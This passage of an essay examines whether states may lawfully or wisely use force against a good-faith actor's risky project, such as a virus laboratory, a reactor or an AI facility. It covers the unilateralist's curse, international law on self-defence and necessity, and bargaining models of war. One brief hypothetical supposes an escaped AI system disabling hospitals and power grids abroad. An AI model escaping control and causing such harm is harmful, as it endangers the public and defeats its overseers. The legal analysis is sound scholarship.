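The mistake also made later warnings harder to believe. The American Interest predicted that the United States would find it nearly impossible to win support for another preventive war. A raid on a harmless laboratory could similarly leave other governments unwilling to listen to a warning about a dangerous one.

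### When any one of nine states can attack

Even if every government judges the evidence carefully, a mistaken attack becomes more likely as more of them are able to attack. Suppose nine states could each destroy a laboratory that is in fact safe. Each studies it independently and has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging the project intolerable and attacking. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.95^9, or about 37 per cent. With twenty such states it would be 64 per cent.

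Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse (*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, 2016). In their model, each of *N* agents estimates the value of an action and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful and each agent has a probability *p* of thinking otherwise, the chance that somebody acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. Armstrong describes the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less (*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, 2016).

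The unilateralist's curse also applies to the builder. The laboratory's government has decided on its own that the benefits justify exposing people in other countries to a risk. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty states that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead, and the average global temperature falls by almost 1°C.

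If the neighbour uses the unilateralist's curse to argue against the director's research, it should in fairness apply the same argument to its own plan for a raid. The director should wonder whether she is too optimistic if other countries could have done the research and decided that it was too dangerous. But if eight other states have studied her laboratory and decided not to attack, the neighbour may be too alarmed, and should consider that before acting. The curse can't be used to judge whose mistake would be worse, since hers might lead to a pandemic and the neighbour's to a war.

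### Deciding together

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people acting for the common good should lower their willingness to act alone by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They suggest three ways to do this.

The simplest way to resolve a disagreement about the risk is to share evidence and discuss it. The neighbour's scientists might discover that they had misread a floor plan, or the director might learn about a fault in her filters. But sharing evidence can expose a government's spies, and details about a virus could help someone turn it into a weapon. People may also still disagree after seeing all the evidence.

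A state can also correct its own judgement by asking what the evidence would suggest if every other state had decided against attacking. In one version of the model, a lone agent should act whenever it estimates a benefit above zero. With two agents, each should wait until its estimate reaches 0.54 times the typical size of an error, and with four, until it equals the typical error. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise argues that the curse does not affect all agents as such. But to make this correction, a government would have to know roughly how many others were considering an attack and how good their judgement was. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could usually do this calculation in practice.

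The remaining way is for each state to keep its own opinion but let the group decide, for instance by majority vote. Suppose that each of the nine states, besides having a 5 per cent chance of condemning a safe project, has a 60 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous one. The result depends on how many must agree:

| States that must agree | Chance of attacking a safe project | Chance of attacking a dangerous project |
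|---|---|---|
| One | 37% | Over 99.9% |
| Two | 7% | 99.6% |
| Five | 0.003% | 73% |
| All nine | Almost nil | 1% |

Requiring the most alarmed state to find one partner before attacking would prevent most of the mistaken attacks and almost none of the justified ones. If all nine states must agree, the most reluctant one decides whether they attack. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

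These figures assume that the states make their mistakes independently. If all nine relied on the same report, they would all be wrong whenever it was wrong, and the chance of attacking a safe project would be 5 per cent whichever rule they followed. A vote among allies who share their intelligence therefore offers much less protection than the table suggests.

It is also unclear who should vote. A vote among the states able to attack would leave out the people a leak or a war would kill. Bostrom and colleagues note that it could also leave out those who never acquired the ability to act because they thought acting was a bad idea. They doubt whether a state should have a vote if it intends to act regardless of the result.

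People developing a risky technology have sometimes restrained themselves. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. Governments that distrust each other would find it harder to agree to such a pause. Where no international law applies, deferring to national law does not help, because the country that most favours the research is the most likely to permit it.

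Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them would do no good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up this objection. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that cases where acting alone succeeded may be easier to remember. Their own list of failures includes Thomas Austin, who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859 for hunting and gave the country one of its worst pests. Even if dissenters like Ellsberg have often been right to publish documents, we can infer little from that about whether governments are right to bomb targets on their own.

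### Attackers with something to gain

The model assumes that everyone wants what is best for the world. A state that would benefit from destroying a rival's laboratory is more likely to convince itself that the laboratory is dangerous. If two of the nine states are rivals of the laboratory's owner, and each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging the laboratory dangerous, the chance of a mistaken attack rises from 37 to 55 per cent.

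*Grasping neither war nor peace* (Banta, 2018) reports a similar worry from Lister, who expects governments considering preventive war to have incentives to get the answer wrong. Banta also describes how Buchanan tries to separate good motives from bad, by defending force against people who are "wrongfully imposing a dire risk" but not force that merely preserves a favourable balance of power. This distinction is hard to apply when a single attack, such as a raid on a rival's laboratory, may serve both purposes.

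The rival may be right about the filters even if it also has a selfish motive for wanting the laboratory destroyed. But that motive is a good reason for others to check the evidence before they accept it.

If a state is accused of a double standard because it runs similar laboratories, it may answer that its own are safer, which foreign inspectors could confirm. If they are no safer, it could close them before attacking. That would reduce the danger without killing anyone and show other governments that its fear was sincere.

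Public rules might discourage double standards. Buchanan and Keohane note that members of the World Trade Organization avoid legal arguments that other members could later use against them. A government that claimed a right to bomb laboratories with poor filters would likewise have to consider whether others could claim a right to bomb its own. But a great power might not worry, because few countries would dare to bomb it.

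### Making attackers answer for their claims

Buchanan and Keohane think preventive force can be justified only within institutions that hold both its supporters and its opponents to account. Their proposal works like this:

1. A state that wants to attack makes a contract with a diverse group of states. It presents its evidence to the Security Council and agrees to a later review.
2. After the attack, an impartial body investigates whether the state's claims were accurate and whether its use of force was proportionate.
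3. If the attack was unjustified, the attacker faces sanctions. If it was justified, the states that opposed it face them instead, and may have to help pay for reconstruction.
4. If the Security Council blocks the attack, the state may take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which has its own procedures for holding the attacker to account.

A powerful state might promise compensation and then refuse to pay. Buchanan and Keohane suggest making it deposit assets beforehand, as in the 1981 settlement of the hostage crisis between the United States and Iran. The Security Council could prevent the attacker from vetoing the review by agreeing in advance to treat votes on it as procedural, since procedural votes can't be vetoed.

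The hearing would suit a good-faith actor better than an aggressor, who could use the warning to hide its weapons. The director could use the warning to answer the charges or repair her filters. A hearing would be too slow for a reactor that may melt down tonight.

The review afterwards would be harder than it was for Iraq. Investigators could find out whether Iraq had weapons by searching for them. If the neighbour has bombed the laboratory, nobody can find out whether the virus would have escaped, and the bombs may have destroyed the filters. The reviewers could still check whether the neighbour had reported its scientists' estimates honestly and how many people the raid had killed. But they couldn't show from a single case that one in a thousand was the wrong estimate.

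Banta collects several other objections. Luban points out that the necessary institutions don't exist. Others argue that only something close to a world government could make powerful states obey. Sutch objects that letting democracies bypass the Security Council would give them special rights over everyone else. Buchanan answers that powerful states have reason to accept the rules because they want allies and credibility, and that weaker states have reason to join to restrain the powerful ones. Shue criticizes the proposal but thinks it could reduce the fear of surprise attacks. Nobody has tried the proposal, so neither side has much evidence.

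Lee's *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) also disputes the argument for preventive force, though Banta reports that Lee finds the proposed institutions ingenious. Banta himself objects that they don't do enough about the harm that follows a war. He imagines the 2003 invasion of Iraq following all the rules, and concludes that the harm it left behind could still have outweighed its benefits. This objection is weaker against a raid on one building, unless the raid leads to a wider war.

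### Why private attackers have no such authority

Eliezer Yudkowsky published an essay against private violence in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI. Yudkowsky believes that a machine far more intelligent than people would probably kill everyone, and he wants an international ban on building one, with force as a last resort. But the essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), argues that the force must come from law.

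In a well-run state, he writes, force is predictable and avoidable, and it comes from a few known sources. People who pay their taxes know that nobody will shoot them for not paying. Even if the law is unjust, they can learn what it requires, but they can't learn the rules of every stranger who might decide to attack.

He also argues that private violence would not work. A ban has to cover the whole world, because a machine built in one country could kill people in every other. If one company closed, others would buy the computer chips it had wanted, and if one researcher were gone, others would soon make the same discoveries. Violence also reduces public sympathy for a movement.

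This second argument depends on facts about the AI industry. If only one laboratory in the world held a dangerous virus, destroying it might remove the danger. The unilateralist's curse gives a reason that doesn't depend on such facts. If a million people could attack laboratories, and each had a one in 100,000 chance of wrongly deciding to do so, a mistaken attack would be almost certain. No one could check their evidence beforehand, negotiate with them or count on them to compensate their victims.

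One reader of the essay accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that states always provide it. The reader argued that Parliament was justified in using force against Charles I in the English Civil War because it was upholding rules that the king had broken. The example shows that being a government is not enough to make an attacker legitimate. But it gives little support to a lone attacker's claim to legitimacy, since Parliament was a public body with established procedures.

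Others questioned whether violence fails, citing the American Revolution. Someone pointed out in reply that Yudkowsky had been speaking especially of states with functioning police. One commenter, who had reviewed the research on protests, was 80 per cent confident that violent protests don't work and 90 per cent confident that peaceful ones do. Another suspected that researchers would be reluctant to publish the opposite result.

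Yudkowsky's standard also counts against a government that attacks without warning. The director broke no rule she could have known about, so she had no way to avoid the raid. To meet the standard, the neighbour would have to announce which kinds of work it would not tolerate, apply the same limits to its own laboratories and give her time to comply. Dipert would leave the conditions for preventive war unspecified, and he fears that a state that renounced such war altogether would encourage its enemies to arm up to the moment of attack. That fear is reasonable about enemies, but the neighbour would get what it wanted if the director used the warning to bring her laboratory just within the announced limits.

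## What does international law allow?

Bombing the director's laboratory would almost certainly be illegal, even if the neighbour announced its limits and gave her time to comply. Foreign forces can lawfully act against the laboratory if its government lets them in or the United Nations Security Council authorises them. The neighbour's other legal arguments are much weaker.

### The ban on force

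Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Martin and Moore (2025), in *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance*, study how states might react to a climate-cooling scheme they fear. They explain that the Charter allows force only when the Security Council authorises it or when a state is defending itself or an ally against an armed attack.

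Using force in another state doesn't violate the ban if that state consents. An aggressor is very unlikely to consent, but a government whose reactor is failing might well ask for foreign engineers or even soldiers.

Most lawyers regard the ban on using force as a peremptory norm, a rule that binds every state and allows no exceptions beyond those built into it. Some think only the ban on aggression, meaning the more serious uses of force, has this status.

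Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether a state must wait until it is attacked. Some take the words literally and think it must. Others think "inherent" refers to an older right, which allowed a state to stop an attack that was about to happen.

The usual test for that older right comes from a dispute over an American steamer, the Caroline. In 1837 the ship was carrying men and supplies to rebels in Canada, then a British colony. The American government had not supported this. British forces attacked the ship while it was moored in the United States, set it on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls, and an American was killed. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no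 moment for deliberation". Its response also had to be proportionate.

Webster's test permits some pre-emptive attacks but no preventive wars. In 2002 the United States tried to loosen it by arguing that weapons of mass destruction were so dangerous that a state could act before an attack was imminent. The jurist Tom Ruys, whom Martin and Moore quote, reports that international lawyers almost unanimously reject this argument.

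Webster's test allows self-defence only when the need is immediate and leaves no time for deliberation. The virus laboratory's neighbour fails it, because it has had time to exchange letters with the director. A reactor that will melt down tonight fits the test much better. But neither case involves an actual or imminent attack, which a claim of self-defence requires.

### Why an accident is not an armed attack

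In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice described armed attacks as the "most grave" forms of the use of force. Force here means military force, so even ruinous economic sanctions don't count. A laboratory leak involves no military force, so a neighbouring state can't treat it as an armed attack.

This is harsh on the people downwind, because the virus would be just as deadly to them if it had come from a bomb. A lawyer for the attacker might argue that the harm should matter legally, regardless of how it came about. The best support for this is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a group of experts' account of how international law applies to cyber operations. They concluded that a cyber operation can be an armed attack if its scale and effects resemble those of a conventional one. Martin (2020), in *Atmospheric Intervention?*, points out that most of them also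 thought an intent to cause harm was unnecessary. The lawyer could then argue that if an armed attack requires neither weapons nor hostile intent, a leak that kills 100,000 people could be one.

One answer is that the experts were discussing operations that somebody carries out. A hacker whose program spreads further than he planned has still carried out an operation, whereas the director has only run a laboratory whose filters failed. The neighbour also wants to act before the leak, so it would have to stretch the law twice, by counting an accident as an attack and by counting an accident with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening as imminent.

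Martin argues that responsibility is also hard to establish for climate change, because every state contributes to it and the harm is spread over the whole world and many years. Mexico could hardly prove that Canadian oil production had caused a particular threat to its security. This objection is weaker for a laboratory or a reactor, where there is one site to blame. A cooling scheme falls in between, since everybody would know who was running it but might not know whether it had caused a particular drought.

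Martin expects frightened governments to make such arguments anyway and thinks other states should reject them. If a state could defend itself against something that was not even a use of force, it would be unclear when the right to self-defence applied, and wars would become much more frequent.

### The plea of necessity

A government that can't claim self-defence might admit the breach and plead a state of necessity. The conditions for this plea are in Article 25 of the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drew up:

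- Breaking the obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril.
- Doing so does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole.
- The obligation does not itself rule out the plea.
- The state making the plea did not contribute to the emergency.

The plea of necessity does not depend on whether anyone is hostile or at fault, so it suits a danger from a good-faith actor better than self-defence does. Protecting millions of people from a virus is surely an essential interest, but the neighbour would have trouble meeting the other conditions. Bombing is not the only way to protect people if the director would admit inspectors. A small chance of a leak at some unknown date is hardly an imminent peril. A raid that kills people in a foreign city also seriously damages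 that country's essential interests. Finally, the neighbour could not rely on the plea if it had contributed to the danger, for example by selling the laboratory its faulty filters.

A neighbour facing a far more urgent danger might meet all four conditions, but under Article 26, necessity can't excuse the breach of a peremptory norm. If the whole ban on force is peremptory, necessity can never excuse an attack. Martin treats it as settled that necessity does not justify force in international law. A lawyer who thought only the ban on aggression was peremptory could still try pleading necessity for something much smaller than a raid, such as saboteurs disabling one machine in an empty building.

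Martin compares this with *R v Dudley and Stephens*, a nineteenth-century English murder case. Two shipwrecked sailors had killed and eaten the cabin boy, Richard Parker, and the court rejected their defence of necessity, stressing that Parker had been no danger to them. Martin asks whether the answer should change if Parker had been trying to throw their only drinking water overboard. The director is more like this hypothetical Parker, and her cleaner is like the real one. A moral philosopher might therefore treat the two women differently, but the law of necessity does not permit killing either.

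*Necessity defence*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, warns that "military necessity" is separate from the state of necessity. It adds that the rules for conduct in war do not allow a state to invoke the state of necessity unless they expressly mention it. An attacker could not cite the emergency to excuse bombing the houses around the laboratory.

### The Torrey Canyon

Britain once bombed a foreign ship to limit the damage from an accident, and lawyers often discuss the case as an example of necessity. On 18 March 1967 the Torrey Canyon, a supertanker carrying about 119,000 tons of crude oil to Milford Haven in Wales, ran aground on a reef between Land's End and the Scilly Isles. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Ships that Changed the Law*, the captain had calculated that he must catch that night's high tide at the harbour or wait about a week.

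Nobody had meant any harm, though someone may have been careless. The ship belonged to a Bermudian company, flew the Liberian flag and had an Italian crew. British Petroleum, which the British government partly owned, had chartered it.

The reef lay outside Britain's territorial waters, which then extended three miles from the coast. The Spectator (1967) called the accident "a jurist's dream" and raised the question of whether the reef was within English jurisdiction. According to MarineLink's *Today in Maritime History*, the government decided to bomb the ship after salvage efforts failed and more oil began to escape, in the hope of burning the oil that was left. Navy and air force planes attacked the wreck, but oil still washed up on beaches in the British Isles and France.

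Britain offered no legal justification for the bombing, but stressed that the danger was extreme and that it had tried everything else first. Other governments did not protest, which suggests they found the bombing tolerable but doesn't prove they thought it was legal. Liberia, for example, may have seen no point in defending a wreck.

The episode led to new rules. The British prime minister, Harold Wilson, asked the UN's maritime organisation for an emergency meeting, and by May 1967 it had drafted 21 proposals for study, as Infomarine recounts. In 1969 states adopted a convention on intervention on the high seas. It lets a coastal state act against a foreign ship after an accident at sea if oil pollution poses a grave and imminent danger to its coast. The state must first consult the country whose flag the ship flies, except in extreme urgency. Its measures must be proportionate, it must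 try to avoid risking lives, and it owes compensation if it does more damage than was reasonably necessary. The convention does not cover warships.

This is the closest the law comes to permitting force against a good-faith actor, but it would not help the laboratory's neighbour. Suppose Britain had bombed the tanker while it sat undamaged in a French harbour with its crew on board, because British experts put the chance of a spill at one in a thousand. France would certainly have protested, since Britain would have killed people on French territory over a prediction that the French might reasonably have disputed. The actual ship was on a reef, already leaking, with nobody aboard. No government had to give up control of its own land, and nobody was going to fire back.

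### What the laboratory's government owes its neighbours

The neighbour may still have a good legal complaint. States must ensure that activities on their territory don't damage the environment of other countries. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states this duty alongside their right to use their own resources. In an early example, the Trail Smelter case, the United States complained about fumes drifting across the border from a smelter in Canada. An arbitral tribunal gave its final decision in 1941.

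A state can cause an accident without breaching this duty. *Ecological Intervention* notes that the victim must show that the other state caused the harm and failed to take due care. The laboratory's government may have done nothing unlawful if the virus escapes by a route that nobody could have foreseen, but it has probably broken the law if its inspectors knew that the filters were failing and did nothing.

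Some obligations apply before anything goes wrong. Martin and Moore conclude that a state planning an activity that might harm others must take due care, which includes assessing the environmental effects. It must also notify and consult the countries at risk, and work with them to manage the danger. The director's government could therefore breach its obligations just by refusing to discuss the neighbour's warning. If it ignored these duties and the virus then escaped, it might have to pay reparations.

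The duties are much harder to enforce in advance. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973 over its nuclear tests. France agreed to stop testing, so the court never had to decide whether the tests were lawful. A government determined to continue might have been harder to stop.

If the laboratory's government is in breach, the neighbour can respond with countermeasures, which means suspending some of its own obligations towards that government until it complies. For example, it might withhold trade benefits promised by treaty. But Article 50 of the Commission's articles prohibits countermeasures that involve the threat or use of force. Martin goes further and argues that even a flagrant breach of environmental law does not strengthen a legal case for force. He expects it to strengthen the political case, though, because a government can more easily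 rally support against a country it can call a lawbreaker.

### Asking the Security Council

The Security Council can act even if there has been no armed attack or breach of the law. It decides under Article 39 of the Charter whether there is a threat to international peace, and can then order measures such as economic sanctions under Article 41 or authorise force under Article 42.

The Council has already applied this power to a danger that nobody intended. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. It had recognised in 1992 that ecological instability could also be such a threat. Martin and Moore think that a state's decision to cool the climate on its own would very likely qualify. A laboratory about to start a pandemic presumably would too.

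Authorising force would be a much bigger step. The Security Council's best-known authorisations concerned North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, Iraq's occupation of Kuwait in 1990 and the threat to civilians in Libya in 2011. In all three cases, the target was using or threatening violence. A good-faith actor is doing neither. The Council would still have the legal power to authorise an attack, but little precedent for doing so.

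Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a proposal to authorize force. Martin and Moore expect that a state capable of cooling the climate would have at least one ally among them. The obstacle is greater for advanced AI, because the leading developers are based in the United States and China, which both have vetoes. A veto can also block sanctions that might have changed the target's mind, leaving states that fear a catastrophe with fewer peaceful options.

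The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, might offer a way round a veto in the Security Council. In 1950, after a Soviet veto in the Council, the Assembly passed its "Uniting for Peace" resolution, which claimed a role for it in recommending the use of force. Martin thinks there are persuasive arguments that the Assembly can authorise force in some circumstances, though others dispute this. Going through the Assembly would at least give a vote to poor countries, which may suffer most from a changed climate but seldom sit on the Council.

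### Should there be a new exception?

In *Ecological Intervention*, Eckersley distinguishes three situations: an environmental emergency that crosses borders, destruction of nature that also violates human rights, and destruction of nature that does not. Her Chernobyl-type case belongs to the first. A meltdown is not an armed attack, so calling the response "ecological self-defense" does not bring it within Article 51 of the UN Charter. She acknowledges that force in the second situation has the same precarious legal status as humanitarian intervention, in which outsiders use force to stop atrocities inside another country.

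Eckersley would want any intervention to pass a "fairly stiff test". Ideally it would have some precedent in international law, meet the conditions of a just war and seem legitimate to most states. *On Not Being Green about Ecological Intervention* replies that even if armed action might sometimes make sense in an immediate catastrophe, that doesn't mean states should have a right to it. The Maldives, which rising seas could flood, might claim the same right against the United States, Europe and Japan for their greenhouse gas emissions. The Maldives could not invade, but they might arrange for others to attack power stations, which few supporters of ecological intervention have in mind.

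The reply also raises concerns about pretexts, but it cites a counterargument by the lawyer Ryan Goodman. He thinks that leaders who justify a war on humanitarian grounds find it harder to escalate because they have to keep to that justification. If he is right, a government that bombed the laboratory to prevent a leak would find it awkward to then occupy the country.

Martin imagines how a new exception might arise. In his story, set in 2030, Brazil keeps clearing the Amazon and building coal-fired power stations despite UN sanctions. An American-led coalition threatens force, and a warship then fires missiles at a power complex early on a Sunday, when civilian workers are unlikely to be there. The coalition defends the strike with arguments that governments had already used about terrorism, cyber attacks and atrocities.

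Its strongest argument would build on humanitarian intervention. If a government loses some of its protection from outside interference by harming its own people, it should lose more by endangering everyone. But humanitarian intervention without the Security Council's approval is not established law either. The other side could also use the argument. Martin and Moore note that a state cooling the climate could describe its own programme as a humanitarian intervention to save people from deadly heat. The director could say much the same about her vaccine.

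Martin says he is predicting such claims, not recommending them, and he thinks states should resist relaxing the law. But he admits one of his usual objections is weaker here. He had opposed looser rules on using force against terrorism because more frequent wars seemed worse than the threat itself. He thinks 6°C of warming by 2100, however, would do far more harm than armed conflict, except perhaps a nuclear war between superpowers.

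An attack on a project in a nuclear-armed country could start that kind of war. His usual objection still holds for a reactor or an ordinary laboratory, where much less is at stake.

### Force against AI facilities

Lawyers have begun to apply these rules to AI. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* considers sabotage between states competing over AI. It starts from the same ban on force, which allows force only with consent, with Security Council authorisation or in self-defence. Fear that a rival's system will escape control gives a state no additional right to attack.

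The law is less clear once a system has escaped. Suppose it disables hospitals and power grids abroad. Under the *Tallinn Manual*'s approach, the effects might be severe enough to count as an armed attack, even though the developer never wanted them. But this leaves open whether the developer's state has used force. That depends on whether the ban on force requires intention and how closely a state's conduct must be connected to the harm, two issues that Buchan (2026) examines in *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force*. Even if the victims could then claim self-defence, this would not have entitled them to bomb the developer years earlier.

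An attacker would also have to obey the law of armed conflict, which governs how states fight whether or not they were entitled to start. During the war with Iran in 2026, Iranian forces struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Just Security argues that Iran's bombardment began an armed conflict with both countries, and that this law therefore applied to the strikes. Its analysis sets aside whether Iran had any right to use force there.

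León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept (2026) that the legality of a strike on a data center depends on whether it is "genuinely serving the military operations of a party to the conflict" at the time. The attacker must also gain a definite advantage from hitting it. Separating military from civilian computing is often very difficult, though the Pentagon keeps some classified work apart from ordinary customers' data.

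Under this test, a data centre is not a military target merely because its owners might lose control of what they are building. If it also handled targeting for an army at war, that army's enemy might be allowed to strike it for that reason, however safe its AI was.

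## Does force lower the risk more than help, payment or persuasion?

A lawful attack may still fail to make anyone safer. If the neighbour bombs the laboratory, both countries lose people and money, and they may end up in a war that neither wanted. The neighbour might do better to pay for new air filters, depending on why the two governments failed to agree and what the laboratory's owners would do after a raid.

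### Why states fight when both would lose

Many political scientists think of war as a failure to bargain. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two states dividing $100. If they fight, each pays $20 for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each state, and both would do better with any peaceful split that gave each more than $30.

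Suppose the first state would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would do harm worth *a* to the first state and *b* to the second, measured as shares of what they are fighting over. Both prefer peace if the first state's share lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. Such a share exists whenever war does any harm, provided the states don't enjoy gambling and can divide what they are disputing. Fearon thinks they usually can, because one side can add money or a concession on another issue.

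He finds two convincing reasons why states that reason well might fight anyway. One is that each state knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other doesn't. If both are sure of winning, each will demand at least $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them. They could share what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, and a state that reveals how it plans to win may lose its advantage.

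The other reason is that no authority stands above states to hold them to their promises. Fearon thinks preventive wars happen because of this. Suppose one state's chance of winning a war is about to rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂. It would like to promise that it won't use its new strength to demand more, but nobody can make it keep the promise, and the other state knows that. If war costs the declining state *c*, and both states value each period at δ times the one before, the declining state attacks now when

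δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

If the rising state's chance of victory goes from 30 to 80 per cent and δ is 0.9, the left side is 0.42. If the war would do the declining state as much harm as everything in dispute is worth for one period, *c* is 1 and the right side is only 0.01. The declining state therefore attacks, even though the two states agree about every fact.

In Fearon's account, a declining state may attack a rising rival because it fears the peace it would have to accept once the rival was stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to invade. He gives the example of the 1991 war over Kuwait, when nobody thought Iraq would invade the United States, but control of so much oil would have given Iraq a great deal of bargaining power. Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the same mechanism also explains some pre-emptive attacks. Fearon adds that a rising state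 can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of whatever is making it stronger.

### When an accident would hurt both sides

The virus laboratory doesn't fit this account well. Its government is not growing stronger, wants nothing from the neighbour and would lose its own citizens in a leak.

We can use a small model to see how much this changes. A builder has a project worth 10 to it, in any unit. If there were an accident, the builder and its rival would each lose 100. The rival can attack, but it would lose 12 by doing so. We assume for now that an attack always ends the project.

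Suppose both sides agree on the chance of an accident. The builder stops if that chance is above 10 per cent, because its own expected loss is then greater than the project's value. The rival attacks only above 12 per cent, because below that it would lose more by attacking than it would save. With these numbers, the builder stops before the rival would want to attack, so two states that agree about the risk never fight over it, even if neither trusts the other.

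At a risk of 8 per cent, the builder carries on for an expected gain of 2, while the rival still expects to lose 8. The rival has good reason to pay the builder to stop, but not to attack it. The result also depends on the project being worth less than the attack costs. If the project were worth 15, the builder would carry on at 13 per cent and the rival would attack.

Now suppose the builder thinks the chance of an accident is 2 per cent and the rival thinks it is 20. The builder expects to gain 8 by continuing, which is the project's value of 10 less an expected loss of 2. The rival expects to lose 20 if the builder continues, so it attacks, at a cost to itself of 12. But the builder would have stopped for any payment above 8, and the rival would have paid up to 12 to avoid attacking. A payment of 10 would have left each side better off by its own estimate, without either changing its mind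 about the danger.

A builder may also disregard part of the harm to its own country. A minister who expects to be out of office by the time of an accident, or who cares little about the province where the laboratory stands, might count only 30 of the 100. She would then stop the project only if the risk was above 33 per cent. If the risk is between 12 and 33 per cent, the rival attacks even though the two governments agree on all the facts.

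| Chance of an accident, as each side sees it | Harm the builder counts | Does the builder continue? | Would the rival attack? | Payment that both would prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 11% | 100 | No | No | None needed |
| Both say 8% | 100 | Yes | No | 2 to 8 |
| Builder says 2%, rival says 20% | 100 | Yes | Yes | 8 to 12 |
| Both say 20% | 30 | Yes | Yes | 4 to 12 |

Persuasion can prevent the attack in the third row without bringing the two sides to agreement. It only has to convince the rival that the risk is below 12 per cent, or the builder that it is above 10. Fearon assumes that fully rational people with the same information would reach the same estimate, and he attributes disagreements caused by complexity to the limits of human reasoning. Complexity causes most of the dispute over the virus. Both governments can study the same floor plans and still disagree, so sharing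 the files may only narrow the disagreement.

Help can work even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose the rival could pay 4 for better containment that, by its own estimate, would reduce the risk from 20 to 5 per cent. It would still expect to lose 5, for a total of 9, compared with 12 for an attack. The builder would keep its project and get equipment it probably considers unnecessary.

Payment is harder to arrange, because each side has to rely on promises it can't easily check. The builder could take the money and continue in secret, and the rival could pay the first instalment and keep the rest once the laboratory was gone. Each side also gains by misleading the other about its price. The builder will claim that the project is worth more than 10, and the rival will claim that it can't afford 12. Inspectors and staged payments reduce the risk of broken promises, because an engineer can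 see whether a reactor has been shut down. They would do little for Fearon's declining state, which needs to know how a stronger rival will behave years later.

A believable threat of attack lowers the price of getting the builder to stop. If the builder is certain that the rival will otherwise attack, it compares the payment with losing the project for nothing, so it might stop for 1 instead of 8. This is a serious argument for keeping the option of force during negotiations. But a rival that is only bluffing will make the same threat, so the builder may not believe it. A builder that does believe it could instead move the project somewhere bombs can't reach.

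### What strikes on nuclear programmes achieved

The best evidence about how governments respond to such attacks comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. The attackers feared what the targeted governments intended to do with a bomb, so none of these cases tests force against a good-faith actor. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is also weak evidence about stopping a project, because Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme by then.

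Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* that Israel's destruction of the Osirak reactor in 1981 forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route to a bomb, but also set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Despite gross inefficiency, that programme had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapon by 1991. Many people nonetheless regard the raid as a success, because Iraq still had no bomb when it went to war with the United States that year.

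Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, also doubts that the raid delayed Iraq substantially, partly because the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium. Saddam Hussein might have ordered a weapons programme later even if Israel had left Osirak alone. But if Braut-Hegghammer is right, Israel destroyed a reactor that Iraq meant to learn from, and Iraq responded by trying much harder to build a bomb.

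In 2007 Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar in Syria that it believed was a reactor. No evidence has emerged that Syria rebuilt it, which makes this the most encouraging case for supporters of such attacks. But Syria had little nuclear industry to rebuild with, and civil war broke out there four years later.

In the Belfer Center's 2011 policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the nuclear program is. An attack may lead a state at an early stage to decide that starting again is too expensive, but it may speed up a state that has already mastered the technology, which can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to want a deterrent. For states between these stages, the effects are mixed. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and it rests on very few cases. She counts only three attacks aimed specifically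 at nuclear sites up to that time, including the sabotage of a heavy water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War.

She named Iran as a country where an attack might backfire. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed it for twelve days, and destroyed or badly damaged the three uranium-enrichment plants known to be operating. Fortune (2025) reported an early American assessment that the centrifuges had largely survived. American intelligence agencies later viewed the strikes more favourably. They estimated that Iran had been three to six months from being able to build a bomb before the attack, and nine months to a year afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say*.

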